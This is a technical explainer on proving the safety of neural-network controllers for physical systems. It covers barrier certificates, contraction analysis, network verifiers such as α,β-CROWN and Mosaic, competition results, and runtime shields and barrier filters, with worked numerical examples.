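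Neural certificates don't require choosing a degree and can handle cosines and exponentials, but they are harder to check. Vertovec and colleagues replace the logic solver with bound propagation. They divide the region into small simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three), compute guaranteed linear bounds on B, its gradient and the plant's motion over each one, and test whether those bounds are enough to prove the barrier condition there. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the method splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again. Most of the splitting happens where B or the barrier condition is close to zero.

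On two of their benchmarks, this took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took about 11 and 30 minutes for the same networks. On two others, dReal timed out. The method sometimes fails when it also has to find the certificate. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, it certified four of eight systems, but all four certificates passed the exact recheck.

### Contraction

A different approach is to compare two paths of the same system. If any two paths get steadily closer, the system is contracting, and the effects of a bad start fade away. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a controller together with a second network that defines how to measure distance. This second network outputs a matrix M(x) at each state. The condition is that the matrix

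MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region. J describes how a small change in the state changes the closed loop's motion, so the first two terms give the rate at which neighbouring paths separate or approach. Ṁ accounts for the change in the measure of distance as the system moves. The last term demands a margin, so that the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct).

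To check this over a whole region, they use interval analysis, which computes a range for every entry of a matrix. The ranges depend on how the formula is written, because the computation treats each appearance of a variable as if it varied independently. In an example with one state variable, two algebraically equal expressions gave the ranges −5.75 to 1.5 and −5 to 0. Only the second proves that the quantity is never positive. They must then find the worst matrix whose entries lie in the computed ranges. For ten state variables, the obvious method would require testing more than 10³⁰ matrices, but an existing theorem reduces this to 1,024.

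Harapanahalli and colleagues applied the method to a quadrotor with ten state variables and obtained a controller and a verified region in under 11 minutes. However, a contraction region isn't automatically an inductive invariant. Two paths may approach each other while both leave the region, and the guarantee doesn't apply outside it. Some simulated flights did leave the region, though the controller brought them back. The researchers can guarantee that a flight stays inside if it starts close enough to a planned path and a tube around that path fits within the region. They leave for future work both a proof that the whole region is invariant and the treatment of limits on the control inputs.

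### Monotone systems

The methods so far need much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Alavi and colleagues avoid this for monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. Road traffic can behave this way, since adding cars to one stretch never reduces the number of cars anywhere at the next step.

For such a system, a single evaluation can be enough to check a whole box of states. Suppose every variable lies between 0 and some upper limit, and call the state with every variable at its limit the top corner. If the system starts at the top corner, receives the largest disturbance and exceeds none of the limits, then it also exceeds none of them from any other state in the box, because lower states lead to lower states. Provided that no variable can go below 0, the box is an inductive invariant, however many dimensions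 it has.

Alavi and colleagues extend this idea to less regular sets. They divide the region into boxes and train a network B that is monotone by design. If B is above the threshold at a box's lowest corner, the whole box lies outside the candidate set and needs no step check. Otherwise, the box's highest corner must lead to a state inside the set. These finitely many checks cover every state, so in this case zero training loss proves safety, provided the system is monotone and the simulator is accurate.

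The box checks can be too coarse. In a two-variable traffic example with one-step induction, four boxes weren't enough, and the method succeeded only after refining them into 103,000. Looking more steps ahead reduces the need for small boxes. For a 1,000-variable traffic network, Alavi and colleagues used k-induction with k = 50,000 and needed about 151,000 simulator runs.

The method also requires that if a state is unsafe, every higher state is unsafe too. Upper limits on traffic density or drug concentration meet this condition. The crosswind car doesn't, because it can leave the road on either side, so a position of −4 is unsafe even though the higher position 0 is safe.

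| Study | Systems | State variables | Time | Failures and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | Six benchmarks, including an aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 2 to 4 | 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes, for the check alone | None in their own tests; the slowest check examined about 3 million simplices |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | 644 seconds, including training | No proof that flights stay in the verified region |
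| Alavi and colleagues | Oscillator network modelled on a power grid | 13,659 | 787 seconds, including training | Two rival methods failed, one after 12 hours and one for lack of memory |

The method in the last row uses monotonicity, which the rival methods don't, so its result doesn't show that large systems are easy in general. On a population model, one of the rival methods solved the two-variable version in under a minute but failed to solve the three-variable version in 12 hours. Without some special structure, these searches can still realistically handle only a handful of variables.

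### How a bad candidate shows itself

A candidate set that excludes a starting state is the easiest to detect, because the check involves no motion. The fix is to enlarge the set or accept fewer starting states. Enlarging the set can't help when a car in a crosswind starts 2.5 units from the centre, because the wind can immediately push it off the road.

If the candidate isn't inductive, the verifier returns a state inside the set and a next state outside it. The set can be repaired by removing the first state or adding the second. If the second state is unsafe, the first must be removed, and the states that lead to it may have to be removed too. If the removals reach a starting state, the problem is either the controller or disturbance limits that are too wide for any controller to handle.

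A loose check can fail to confirm a valid certificate, so a useful verifier also tries to prove that a violation is real. Vertovec and colleagues try this on every simplex before splitting it. For ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when the certificate is valid, so any candidate that violates it is invalid.

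A set that is too small is harder to notice because it can pass every check. In the system where x and y swap places, the set containing only the state x = 0, y = 0 is an inductive invariant with no bad states, but it gives no guarantee for any other starting state. This problem is common when the goal is to bring a system to rest at a target state. Engineers then use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path. Because it decreases, the states where its value is below any given level form an invariant if they all lie within the verified region. Training can easily shrink that set towards the target, because a smaller set contains fewer states that could violate the conditions.

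Li and colleagues counter this by sampling some states inside the current set and others well outside it, and by widening the training region to include the paths that return to the target. Their certified or estimated sets have 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Volume exaggerates the gain when there are many variables. For example, a set three times as wide in each of six directions has 729 times the volume. But even a fivefold increase can determine whether a guarantee covers the states in which a machine operates.

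## Proving that a trained network meets its bound

The crosswind car stays on the road with any controller whose output is within 1.25 of the ideal output. To apply this result to a trained network, someone has to prove that the network stays within that limit for all of the infinitely many possible pairs of sensor readings. A network verifier does this by computing with ranges of inputs at once.

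A network small enough to check by hand shows how this works. It has one input, x, and two ReLU neurons, the commonest kind, each of which outputs the larger of 0 and whatever it receives:

u = −0.6·max(0, x) + 0.8·max(0, −x).

Suppose this network controls a plant whose next state is x + u + d, where the disturbance d is at most 0.5 in either direction, and we want x to stay between −1 and 1. If u is always within 0.2 of −0.7x, then x + u is within 0.2 of 0.3x, so the next state is at most 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 away from zero. The network specification is therefore

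|u + 0.7x| ≤ 0.2 for every x from −1 to 1.

We call u + 0.7x the error. The network outputs −0.6x when x is positive and −0.8x when x is negative, so the error is 0.1|x| and never exceeds 0.1. The claim is therefore true. We can check it by hand with two neurons, but a verifier needs a method that also works with thousands.

### From intervals to exact answers

Interval propagation passes a range through the network one operation at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives a range of −0.6 to 0.8 for u. The term 0.7x lies between −0.7 and 0.7, so the error lies between −1.3 and 1.5.

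This bound is correct but far too loose, because an error of 1.5 would require x to be −1 in the formula for u and 1 in the term 0.7x at the same time.

Linear bound propagation takes into account that both terms contain the same x. Instead of a range of numbers, each neuron gets one straight line that stays above its output and one that stays below. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line x/2. In the same way, max(0, −x) lies between −x/2 and (1 − x)/2. For an upper bound on the error, take the lower line for the neuron with the negative weight and the upper line for the other:

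error ≤ −0.6·(x/2) + 0.8·(1 − x)/2 + 0.7x = 0.4.

All the terms in x cancel. The same calculation with the lines swapped gives a lower bound of −0.3. The range from −0.3 to 0.4 is much tighter than the interval result, but it still doesn't prove the claim.

We could have chosen any slope between 0 and 1 for the lower line, since every such line stays below max(0, x). A slope of 0 or 1 would have bounded the error only by −0.7 and 0.7. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In our example, no slope brings the upper bound below 0.4, because at x = 0 the upper line for the second neuron is at 1/2 while the neuron's real output is 0, and that gap alone accounts for the 0.4.

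Splitting the input range at 0 solves this. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs exactly x and the second exactly 0, so the error is −0.6x + 0.7x = 0.1x. For x between −1 and 0, the error is −0.8x + 0.7x = −0.1x. Both are at most 0.1, which proves the claim.

Keeping the linear expressions after the split was important, because plain intervals on the half from 0 to 1 still give an error between −0.6 and 0.7. Plain intervals eventually succeed if we keep halving. With sixteen pieces of width 1/8, the largest upper bound is 0.1875, just under the limit. Sixteen pieces are quick to check for one input, but using pieces of the same width with five inputs would take about a million boxes.

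Exact solvers split on the neurons instead. A mixed-integer program gives each ReLU a switch. When the switch is on, the neuron's input can't be negative and passes through unchanged. When it is off, the input can't be positive and the neuron outputs 0. Once every switch is set, the remaining problem is linear, and the solver can find the largest error exactly. Our network has two switches, so there are four settings. Two cover the positive and negative halves, and the other two are possible only at x = 0. The largest error over all four is 0.1.

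Each neuron doubles the number of settings, so a network with 270 neurons has about 10⁸¹. Solvers rule out most of these without checking each one, but in the worst case the number they must check still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Most leading verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They compute linear bounds and split a region only where the bounds are too loose, much as Vertovec and colleagues do for barrier certificates. A split can divide the input range or fix one neuron as on or off, and in our example the two are equivalent. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and neurons for larger ones.

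Tools also look for a counterexample, usually before they attempt a proof. If our specification had allowed an error of only 0.05, trying x = 1 would have refuted it at once. A verifier that finds neither a proof nor a counterexample in time answers "unknown". (Verifiers also compute with rounded numbers, which can matter when a bound holds only narrowly.)

### A bridge between the network and the plant

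We derived the specification of the small network by hand, from the plant. Zhou and Tripakis automate this step. Given a candidate invariant, they look for an intermediate statement, the bridge predicate, that makes two things true:

1. If the state is in the candidate set and the network computes the action, the bridge holds.
2. If the bridge holds and the plant takes a step, the next state is in the candidate set.

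Together these two statements prove the step condition of the induction. A network verifier checks the first without a model of the plant, and a general logic solver checks the second without the network.

A bridge that describes only the network's outputs can fail even when the system is safe. Zhou and Tripakis show this with the counter that runs from 0 to 3 and then resets. Suppose a network now controls the reset. If the network's output is negative, the counter goes up by 1. Otherwise the counter returns to 0. The network outputs −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and it outputs 1 at 3, so the counter behaves correctly. The strongest true statement about the output alone is that it is either −1 or 1. But this allows an output of −1 at 3, which would take the counter to 4, so the second check fails. The bridge has to record which output goes with which state: either the counter is at 0, 1 or 2 and the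 output is −1, or the counter is at 3 and the output is 1.

Their algorithm builds such a list of pairs. It keeps a queue of boxes, which at first holds only the whole candidate set, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the queue and have the network verifier compute a range that contains every output of the network on that box.
2. Ask the logic solver whether every state in the box, with every output in the range, leads back into the candidate set. If so, add the box and its output range to the bridge.
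3. If instead every such combination leads out of the candidate set, stop, because the candidate is not inductive.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half along each dimension and put the pieces in the queue.

When the queue is empty, the list of pairs is a valid bridge. It needs no separate check against the network, because every output range came from the network verifier.

We can run the algorithm on the small network, with the candidate set from −1 to 1 and disturbances of up to 0.5. On the first box, which is the whole set, the network's output lies between −0.6 and 0.8. The next state could therefore be anywhere from −2.1 to 2.3, so the algorithm splits the box at 0. It then checks the right half as follows.

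| Values of x | Range of u | Range of the next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.6 to 0 | −1.1 to 1.5 | split |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.3 to 0 | −0.8 to 1 | accept |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.6 to −0.3 | −0.6 to 1.2 | split |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.45 to −0.3 | −0.45 to 0.95 | accept |
| 0.75 to 1 | −0.6 to −0.45 | −0.35 to 1.05 | split |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | −0.525 to −0.45 | −0.275 to 0.925 | accept |
| 0.875 to 1 | −0.6 to −0.525 | −0.225 to 0.975 | accept |

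The left half needs three pieces, so the finished bridge has seven pairs, and building it did not require anyone to come up with the formula −0.7x. The pieces are smallest near x = 1, where the state has the least room before it leaves the set.

The algorithm may never stop. If the disturbance can reach 0.6, the candidate set is still an invariant, because the worst next state is exactly 1. But the piece that ends at x = 1 gives a range that goes slightly beyond 1, however narrow the piece is, so the algorithm keeps splitting it. If the disturbance can reach 0.7, the set is no longer an invariant, but the algorithm still doesn't stop. This is because Step 3 refutes a candidate only if every disturbance leads out of the set, and from x = 1 a mild disturbance keeps the state inside.

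### The maze experiments

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object that moves around a plane. The network receives the state, which is the object's position (x, y), and outputs two numbers. Each step adds a tenth of each number to the corresponding coordinate. In a second version, the plant multiplies the movement by an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1. Training rewarded the networks for reaching a goal region. The safety property required x to stay between 0.22 and 0.98 and y between 0.54 and 0.98, and the candidate invariant was a slightly smaller rectangle inside this safe region.

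For comparison, they gave the logic solver Z3 the step condition in one piece, with a one-hour limit. All times are in seconds.

| Neurons | Whole check, predictable plant | Split check, predictable plant | Whole check, unpredictable plant | Split check, unpredictable plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 | 0.7 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 2 × 48 | 410 | 0.5 | 3,002 | 0.4 |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 | 0.4 | over an hour | 0.5 |
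| 2 × 128 | over an hour | 2.2 (refuted) | over an hour | 1.4 |
| 2 × 512 | over an hour | 3.0 | over an hour | 2.3 |
| 2 × 1,024 | over an hour | 1.9 | over an hour | 5.2 |

The time for the split check depends more on the number of splits than on the size of the network. With the predictable plant, the largest network needed 38 splits and the one half its size needed 60. The verifier can cover larger boxes at once when a network's output varies more smoothly.

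For the 2 × 128 network, the method found a box of states inside the rectangle from which every step leaves the rectangle. This refutes the candidate invariant but doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe, because a different rectangle might have worked.

The speed-up is impressive, but the maze is an easy problem. It has only two state variables, so each split makes four boxes, and each additional variable would double that number. Zhou and Tripakis also supplied the candidate invariant by hand, and a rectangle works in the maze because the network controls the object's movement directly. For a plant with momentum, like the crosswind car, the invariant has to restrict combinations of position and velocity, and boxes fit such a set poorly.

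### Starting from a proved control rule

For some plants, control theorists have already found an invariant and proved which actions keep the system inside it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that reuses such proofs for neural networks.

It starts from a permissive control rule, which lists the actions that are safe in each state without choosing among them. The main example is a car following another that travels at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars and v the rate at which the gap changes, so that v is negative when the rear car is catching up. The controller sets a, the rate at which v changes, and updates it at least every T units of time. Full braking makes a equal to B.

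The rule always permits full braking. It permits any other value of a if, after a time T, the gap will still be longer than the distance that full braking would then need:

p + vT + aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B).

A further clause rules out a collision before the time T has passed.

In the experiments, B is 100 and T is 0.1. Suppose the rear car is closing at 100, so it needs a gap of 50 to stop closing in time. With a gap of 61, it may keep its speed, because the gap will still be 51 at the controller's next turn. With a gap of 55, it has to brake at roughly half strength or harder, because keeping its speed would shrink the gap to 45. Within these limits, a network can learn to save fuel or make the ride comfortable.

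Teuber and colleagues use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that every controller that follows the rule avoids a collision for all time. The invariant is that p is positive and at least v²/(2B), so full braking would always be enough to prevent a collision. This proof covers the continuous motion between the controller's decisions, which the proof for the crosswind car does not.

A tool called ModelPlex converts the rule, which is a small program, into the formula that a network verifier needs. This formula is a condition on the old state and the new action that is true only if the rule permits that action in that state. Engineers normally evaluate this condition while the system runs. VerSAILLE instead uses a verifier to prove, in advance, that the network's action satisfies it for every state in the invariant.

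The check is restricted to states in the invariant because a check over all states would nearly always fail. If the gap is 40 and the car is closing at 100, for example, a collision is unavoidable and the rule permits only full braking. Hardly any trained network would output exactly that value. But a car that starts in the invariant never reaches such a state. This follows by induction, since whenever the state is in the invariant, the rule permits the network's action, and the existing proof then guarantees that the next state is in the invariant too.

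The theorem also lets the user restrict the values of the variables, since a network is reliable only on the range it was trained on. The cruise-control experiments restricted the gap to between 0 and 100 and v to between −200 and 200. The guarantee therefore does not cover a run in which the gap grows beyond 100, even though a large gap does not sound dangerous.

### Handling polynomial conditions

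The cruise-control condition contains v² and a², but the network verifiers that Teuber and colleagues built on accept only linear conditions. The condition also combines its parts with "and" and "or" in complicated ways. The second half of their work is a four-stage procedure called Mosaic, which breaks such a condition into problems that an ordinary verifier can solve.

It first encloses each curve between straight lines. For example, when v is between 0 and 100, v² lies below the line 100v and above the line 100v − 2,500. Using more segments fits the curve more closely but produces more cases.

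Mosaic then divides the input space into tiles that don't overlap, so that the same linear conditions on the inputs hold throughout each tile. For each tile, it combines all the forbidden outputs into one question. The verifier then computes the network's possible outputs only once per tile, which saves a lot of work because this step takes the most computation. For one of the aircraft networks described below, Mosaic produced about 19,000 questions, whereas expanding the condition directly could have produced 39 trillion cases.

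The verifier nnenum then answers these questions. When it can't rule out a forbidden output, it returns a region where each neuron is either on for every input or off for every input, so the network is linear there.

Some of these regions are false alarms caused by replacing curves with lines. In the last stage, Mosaic substitutes the linear function for the network and uses a logic solver to check the original polynomial condition, which separates real violations from false ones. This problem is small because its only unknowns are the network's inputs, and the cruise control has two. In theory, this makes Mosaic complete for ReLU networks, meaning it always ends with either a proof or a real violation, though the running time can be exponential.

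Teuber and colleagues also gave the whole problem for their larger cruise-control network to six general-purpose solvers. Mosaic settled it in 87 seconds, but none of the six did. Three ran for 12 hours without an answer, one ran out of memory and two stopped without a result.

### Cruise control and collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise-control networks, one with two layers of 64 neurons and one with four. Each analysis took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and on how closely the lines followed the curves. In the larger network, about 3% of the inputs led to actions that the rule forbids, and some of these caused crashes in simulation.

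Mosaic lists all the regions with violations, so the researchers trained the network further, starting about 13% of the training runs inside those regions. After two rounds, the network met the condition everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with v between −2 and 0.1. They propose a backup controller that brakes in that small region. The guarantee for unlimited time therefore applies to the network and the backup together.

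Of four tools that compute the reachable states step by step, only one proved anything when tested on 0.009% of the states that Mosaic had covered. That tool took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 units of time.

The harder test used published networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six layers of 45 neurons. The permissive rule came from an earlier proof about collision avoidance. Teuber and colleagues considered intruders in level flight between 6 and 40 seconds away, and left out the advisory "clear of conflict".

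| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
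| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the aircraft has been told to climb, and the network changes the instruction to a descent. A near-collision occurs six seconds later.

The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's last stage because the linear approximation alone raised false alarms. The two positive results don't make the system safe, because each advisory determines which network is used next, and a flight that begins with a safe network can continue with an unsafe one. A less thorough search also found violations for these two networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

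A third experiment shows that good test results can mislead. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in random wind, and the airship flew for 30,000 time steps without crashing. The analysis then found possible violations in large parts of the input space. These violations lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces.

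### What network verifiers can handle now

The annual verifier competition gives the best picture of current tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The next year's competition had eleven teams and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in all. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of these, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

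The results also show how much splitting helps. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds once, with optimised slopes and no splitting. It found 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN, though it ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. When a network has few inputs, splitting can more than make up for cruder bounds. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, SuperSimple proved 54 properties out of the 139 that the best tools proved, while Agate, which used plain intervals but split the inputs, proved 85.

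Several of the benchmarks come from control problems.

| Benchmark | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by α,β-CROWN | Tools that settled every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the ACAS Xu networks | 139 | 47 | 3 |
| Neural safety certificates for control tasks | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Lyapunov conditions for a quadrotor moving in a plane | 68 | 12 | 2 |
| Nonlinear cruise control | 34 | 16 | 1 |

Each ACAS Xu problem had a time limit of 116 seconds. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished. But the properties concern single advisories. Teuber and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper that near-collisions still appeared in the closed loop after such checks.

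The safety certificates are closer to what an inductive proof needs. Each problem has two to six state variables and combines the plant, the controller and the certificate in a single network, so a verifier can check the whole step condition directly. Zhou and Tripakis considered this approach in 2023 but abandoned it because verifiers at the time usually couldn't even add a network's input to its output. The quadrotor benchmark also includes the plant, but as a small network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations, so a proof applies to that network and not to the equations themselves.

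Polynomial conditions have also become easier to handle. A new version of the competition's specification language allows nonlinear arithmetic, and the cruise-control benchmark uses it. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 problems and two other tools refuted 17, so at least one problem was both proved and refuted. The rules permit this when a counterexample holds only within a small rounding tolerance.

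A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each concerns small changes to one picture. A controller's specification has to hold over the whole region in which the system operates. Teuber and colleagues made this distinction in 2024, when the largest network they had verified over its full input range had 270 neurons. Even problems about small changes to a picture can be difficult. In a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, the best tool settled 38 of the 60 problems.

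A controller that works from camera images has thousands of inputs, and no simple formula describes which images can occur. To get around this, one competition benchmark for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft puts a second network in front of the controller. The second network is trained to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce, but a real camera may record others.

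## Designing the controller so that the bound always holds

A check on a finished network fails if the verifier finds violations, as it did for six of the eight aircraft networks, or runs out of time. Designers who expect either problem can check every action while the system runs or build the limit into the network. They can also train the network to be easier to verify, and repair it if verification still fails.

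### Shields

A shield is a component that tests each proposed action at run time and replaces it if the safety proof doesn't cover it. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the idea with a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. The controller can accelerate at a rate A or brake at a rate B, and it decides again after at most T seconds. Let g be the distance left and v the speed. As with the cruise control, the invariant is that g is at least the full braking distance, v²/(2B). At every decision, the following happens:

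1. The shield reads g and v.
2. The network proposes an action.
3. If the proposal is to accelerate, the shield checks that g ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B), so that the train could still stop after accelerating for T seconds.
4. If the condition holds, the proposal goes through. If not, the train brakes.

Suppose both rates are 1 metre per second squared, T is 1 second and the train is moving at 20 metres per second. The right-hand side is 20 + 0.5 + 220.5 = 241 metres. With 250 metres left, the network may accelerate. With 230 metres left, the shield brakes instead, and the train can stop with 30 metres to spare.

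A shield that only blocked actions leading off the end of the track within the next second would act too late. With 30 metres left at the same speed, it would allow the train to accelerate, because the train would still be 9.5 metres short of the limit one second later. By then no brake could stop it. The braking distance in the condition prevents this, and it comes from the proof. (ModelPlex can derive the run-time test from the proved control rule, as it did for the cruise control.)

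Because the shield enforces the rule, nobody has to prove anything about the network. The guarantee still depends on the plant model, the sensor readings, the brakes and the shield's own code.

### Why a safe replacement must always exist

The last step works only if the shield has a safe action to substitute. Feng and colleagues therefore require a proof that, in every state of the invariant, the rule permits at least one action. For the train, that action is full braking, which is always permitted and keeps the train in the invariant. A verified network doesn't need this as a separate condition, because the verifier has already shown that the network's own action is acceptable.

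The crosswind car shows how this can go wrong. Its shield would test whether |u + 2·x0 − x1| < 1.25 and, if not, output −2·x0 + x1. Even an untrained network would then keep the car on the road, as long as the steering could carry out the shield's output. In some states of the invariant, only changes in velocity of more than 8.5 pass the test. If the steering can't deliver that, the shield has no safe output to substitute, and rewriting the shield won't help.

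### Changing the action as little as possible

Replacing a gentle acceleration with full braking is safe but crude. A control-barrier-function filter instead looks for the acceptable action closest to the one the network proposed. With the barrier B from before, which is zero or negative inside the safe set, the filter solves this problem at every decision:

minimise |u − proposed u|²
subject to ∇B(x)·f(x) + ∇B(x)·g(x)u ≤ −αB(x), with u within the actuator's limits.

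The state x is known at that moment, so the constraint is linear in u. If the actuator's limits are linear too, this is a quadratic program, a standard kind of problem that solvers handle quickly.

In one dimension we can solve it by hand. A robot is d metres from a wall and directly controls its speed u towards the wall, up to 1 metre per second. We take B = −d, which is positive only if the robot has passed through the wall. B rises at the rate u, so the constraint becomes u ≤ αd. The filter outputs the smaller of the proposed speed and αd.

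Suppose the network outputs a full-speed command when the robot is 5 metres from the wall. With α = 0.1, the filter limits the robot to 0.5 metres per second and slows it further as it approaches, so it takes about 16 seconds to get within 1 metre of the wall. With α = 10, the robot keeps full speed until it is 10 centimetres away and covers the same distance in 4 seconds. Both settings are safe in theory, so the slower approach has no benefit.

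The larger value of α requires more frequent updates, because the condition assumes that the filter updates continuously. If the filter updates only every 0.2 seconds, it may still allow a robot 10 centimetres from the wall to move at full speed and travel 20 centimetres before the next update. For this robot, α times the update interval must not exceed 1.

### Timid controllers and limited actuators

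Engineers often object that filters make a controller too conservative. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to training the network first and then adding a filter with a hand-picked α that is unrelated to what the network learned. They instead build the constraint into the network and train everything together.

The last layer of their network passes on the proposed action if it meets all the linear constraints. Otherwise, the layer computes candidate actions on the boundaries of the constraints and at corners where several boundaries meet, discards those that violate another constraint, and outputs the remaining one closest to the proposal. A candidate needn't be the point on its boundary nearest to the proposal, because the network also learns how far to move along the boundary. This can help a robot go around an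 obstacle instead of stopping in front of it.

A second network learns a state-dependent multiplier for α. B is 0 at the edge of the safe set, so the right-hand side of the constraint is 0 there whatever the multiplier is. Training can therefore make the controller less conservative inside the set without relaxing the condition at the edge.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a point robot that moves in a plane with three obstacles. The cost measures how far each controller departs from a simple command that points straight at the goal and ignores the obstacles.

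| Controller | Cost | Constraint violations | Test time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 1,095 | none | 14.5 |
| Filter, α = 0.1, adjusted by the solver at each step | 574 | none | 13.3 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 379 | none | 13.6 |
| Network trained with penalties for violations | 19 million | 2.7% | 0.4 |
| Constraint layer with learned α | 226 | none | 11.3 |

With α fixed at 0.1, the filtered robot never reached the goal in the ten-second test. The constraint layer had the lowest average cost, though its cost varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 95). Avoiding a solver, which was part of the aim, cut the run time by only about a fifth. Each round of training also took about six times as long with the layer as with the penalised network. In another example, a network with a filter added after training got stuck in a gap between obstacles, while the jointly trained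 one went around.

The other common objection is that the safety condition may require more than the actuators can deliver, and this one is harder to answer. Suppose the robot by the wall controls its acceleration instead of its speed and can brake at 1 metre per second squared at most. The rule "speed at most half the distance" allows 6 metres per second at 12 metres, but stopping from that speed takes 18 metres. The filter's problem then has no solution. Several obstacles can also leave it without a solution if an action that avoids one leads towards another.

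Zhao and colleagues' layer finds an acceptable action whenever one exists. They assume that one exists in every state, which the designer still has to prove. For the train, this is easy because the invariant already includes the braking distance. Joint training can make a controller less conservative, but it can't increase the train's maximum braking force.

### Bounds that tighten as data arrive

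A shield may also be more cautious than necessary because its designer knew too little about the plant. Feng and colleagues study a train on a track with unknown slopes. Gravity works against the brakes on a downhill stretch, so the designer of a fixed shield has to assume the steepest slope everywhere. An adaptive shield starts with this assumption and relaxes it as measurements come in.

Suppose the brakes deliver 1 metre per second squared and the steepest slope takes away at most 0.5 of that. A train at 20 metres per second must then allow 400 metres to stop. Now suppose the train has a sensor that measures the slope's effect with a random error of standard deviation 0.1, and the readings average 0. To be wrong at most once in a million times, the shield has to add 4.75 standard deviations to a single reading. This gives an upper bound of 0.475 on the slope's effect, which only reduces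 the stopping distance to 381 metres. Averaging 25 independent readings divides the allowance by 5, to 0.095, and the distance falls to 221 metres.

This example ignores the fact that the slope may differ between where it was measured and where the train is now. To account for this, the shield adds an allowance that grows with the distance between the two places. Using more readings reduces the noise but includes older ones taken further away. The best number of readings depends on the track and the sensor, and Feng and colleagues let the agent learn it.

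Several restrictions keep this learning from undermining the statistics. The part that chooses which readings to combine has no access to their values, because it could otherwise pick the most favourable ones. It also can't reuse a reading at a later decision. Each new bound uses part of a fixed safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. When the budget runs out, the shield stops deriving bounds from new readings, but the train remains protected. The designer must also prove that tighter bounds never shrink the invariant, so that learning can't make a safe state unsafe.

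The resulting theorem guarantees that a run that starts in the invariant stays safe forever with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget. The experiments used a budget of 1 in 1,000 for the first task below and 1 in 10 million per episode for the others. The returns are average rewards after training.

| Task | Return without shield | Crashes in training without shield | Return with fixed shield | Return with adaptive shield |
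|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on regular tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No shielded agent crashed during training or afterwards, as the theorem predicts, since the simulators obeyed the model. The adaptive shield also recovered a lot of performance. In the bridge task, the robot can't cross safely until it has found the bridge, so the fixed shield made the task impossible. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to switch on its lamp and search along the river. Shielding added at most 15% to the computing time during training.

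In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the barrier filter. While a small quadrotor flies, a neural network learns how wind changes its motion. A second process records the errors in the network's recent predictions and sets a margin large enough to cover a chosen share of them. The filter must then satisfy the barrier condition for every wind effect within that margin of the prediction. The margin shrinks as the predictions improve.

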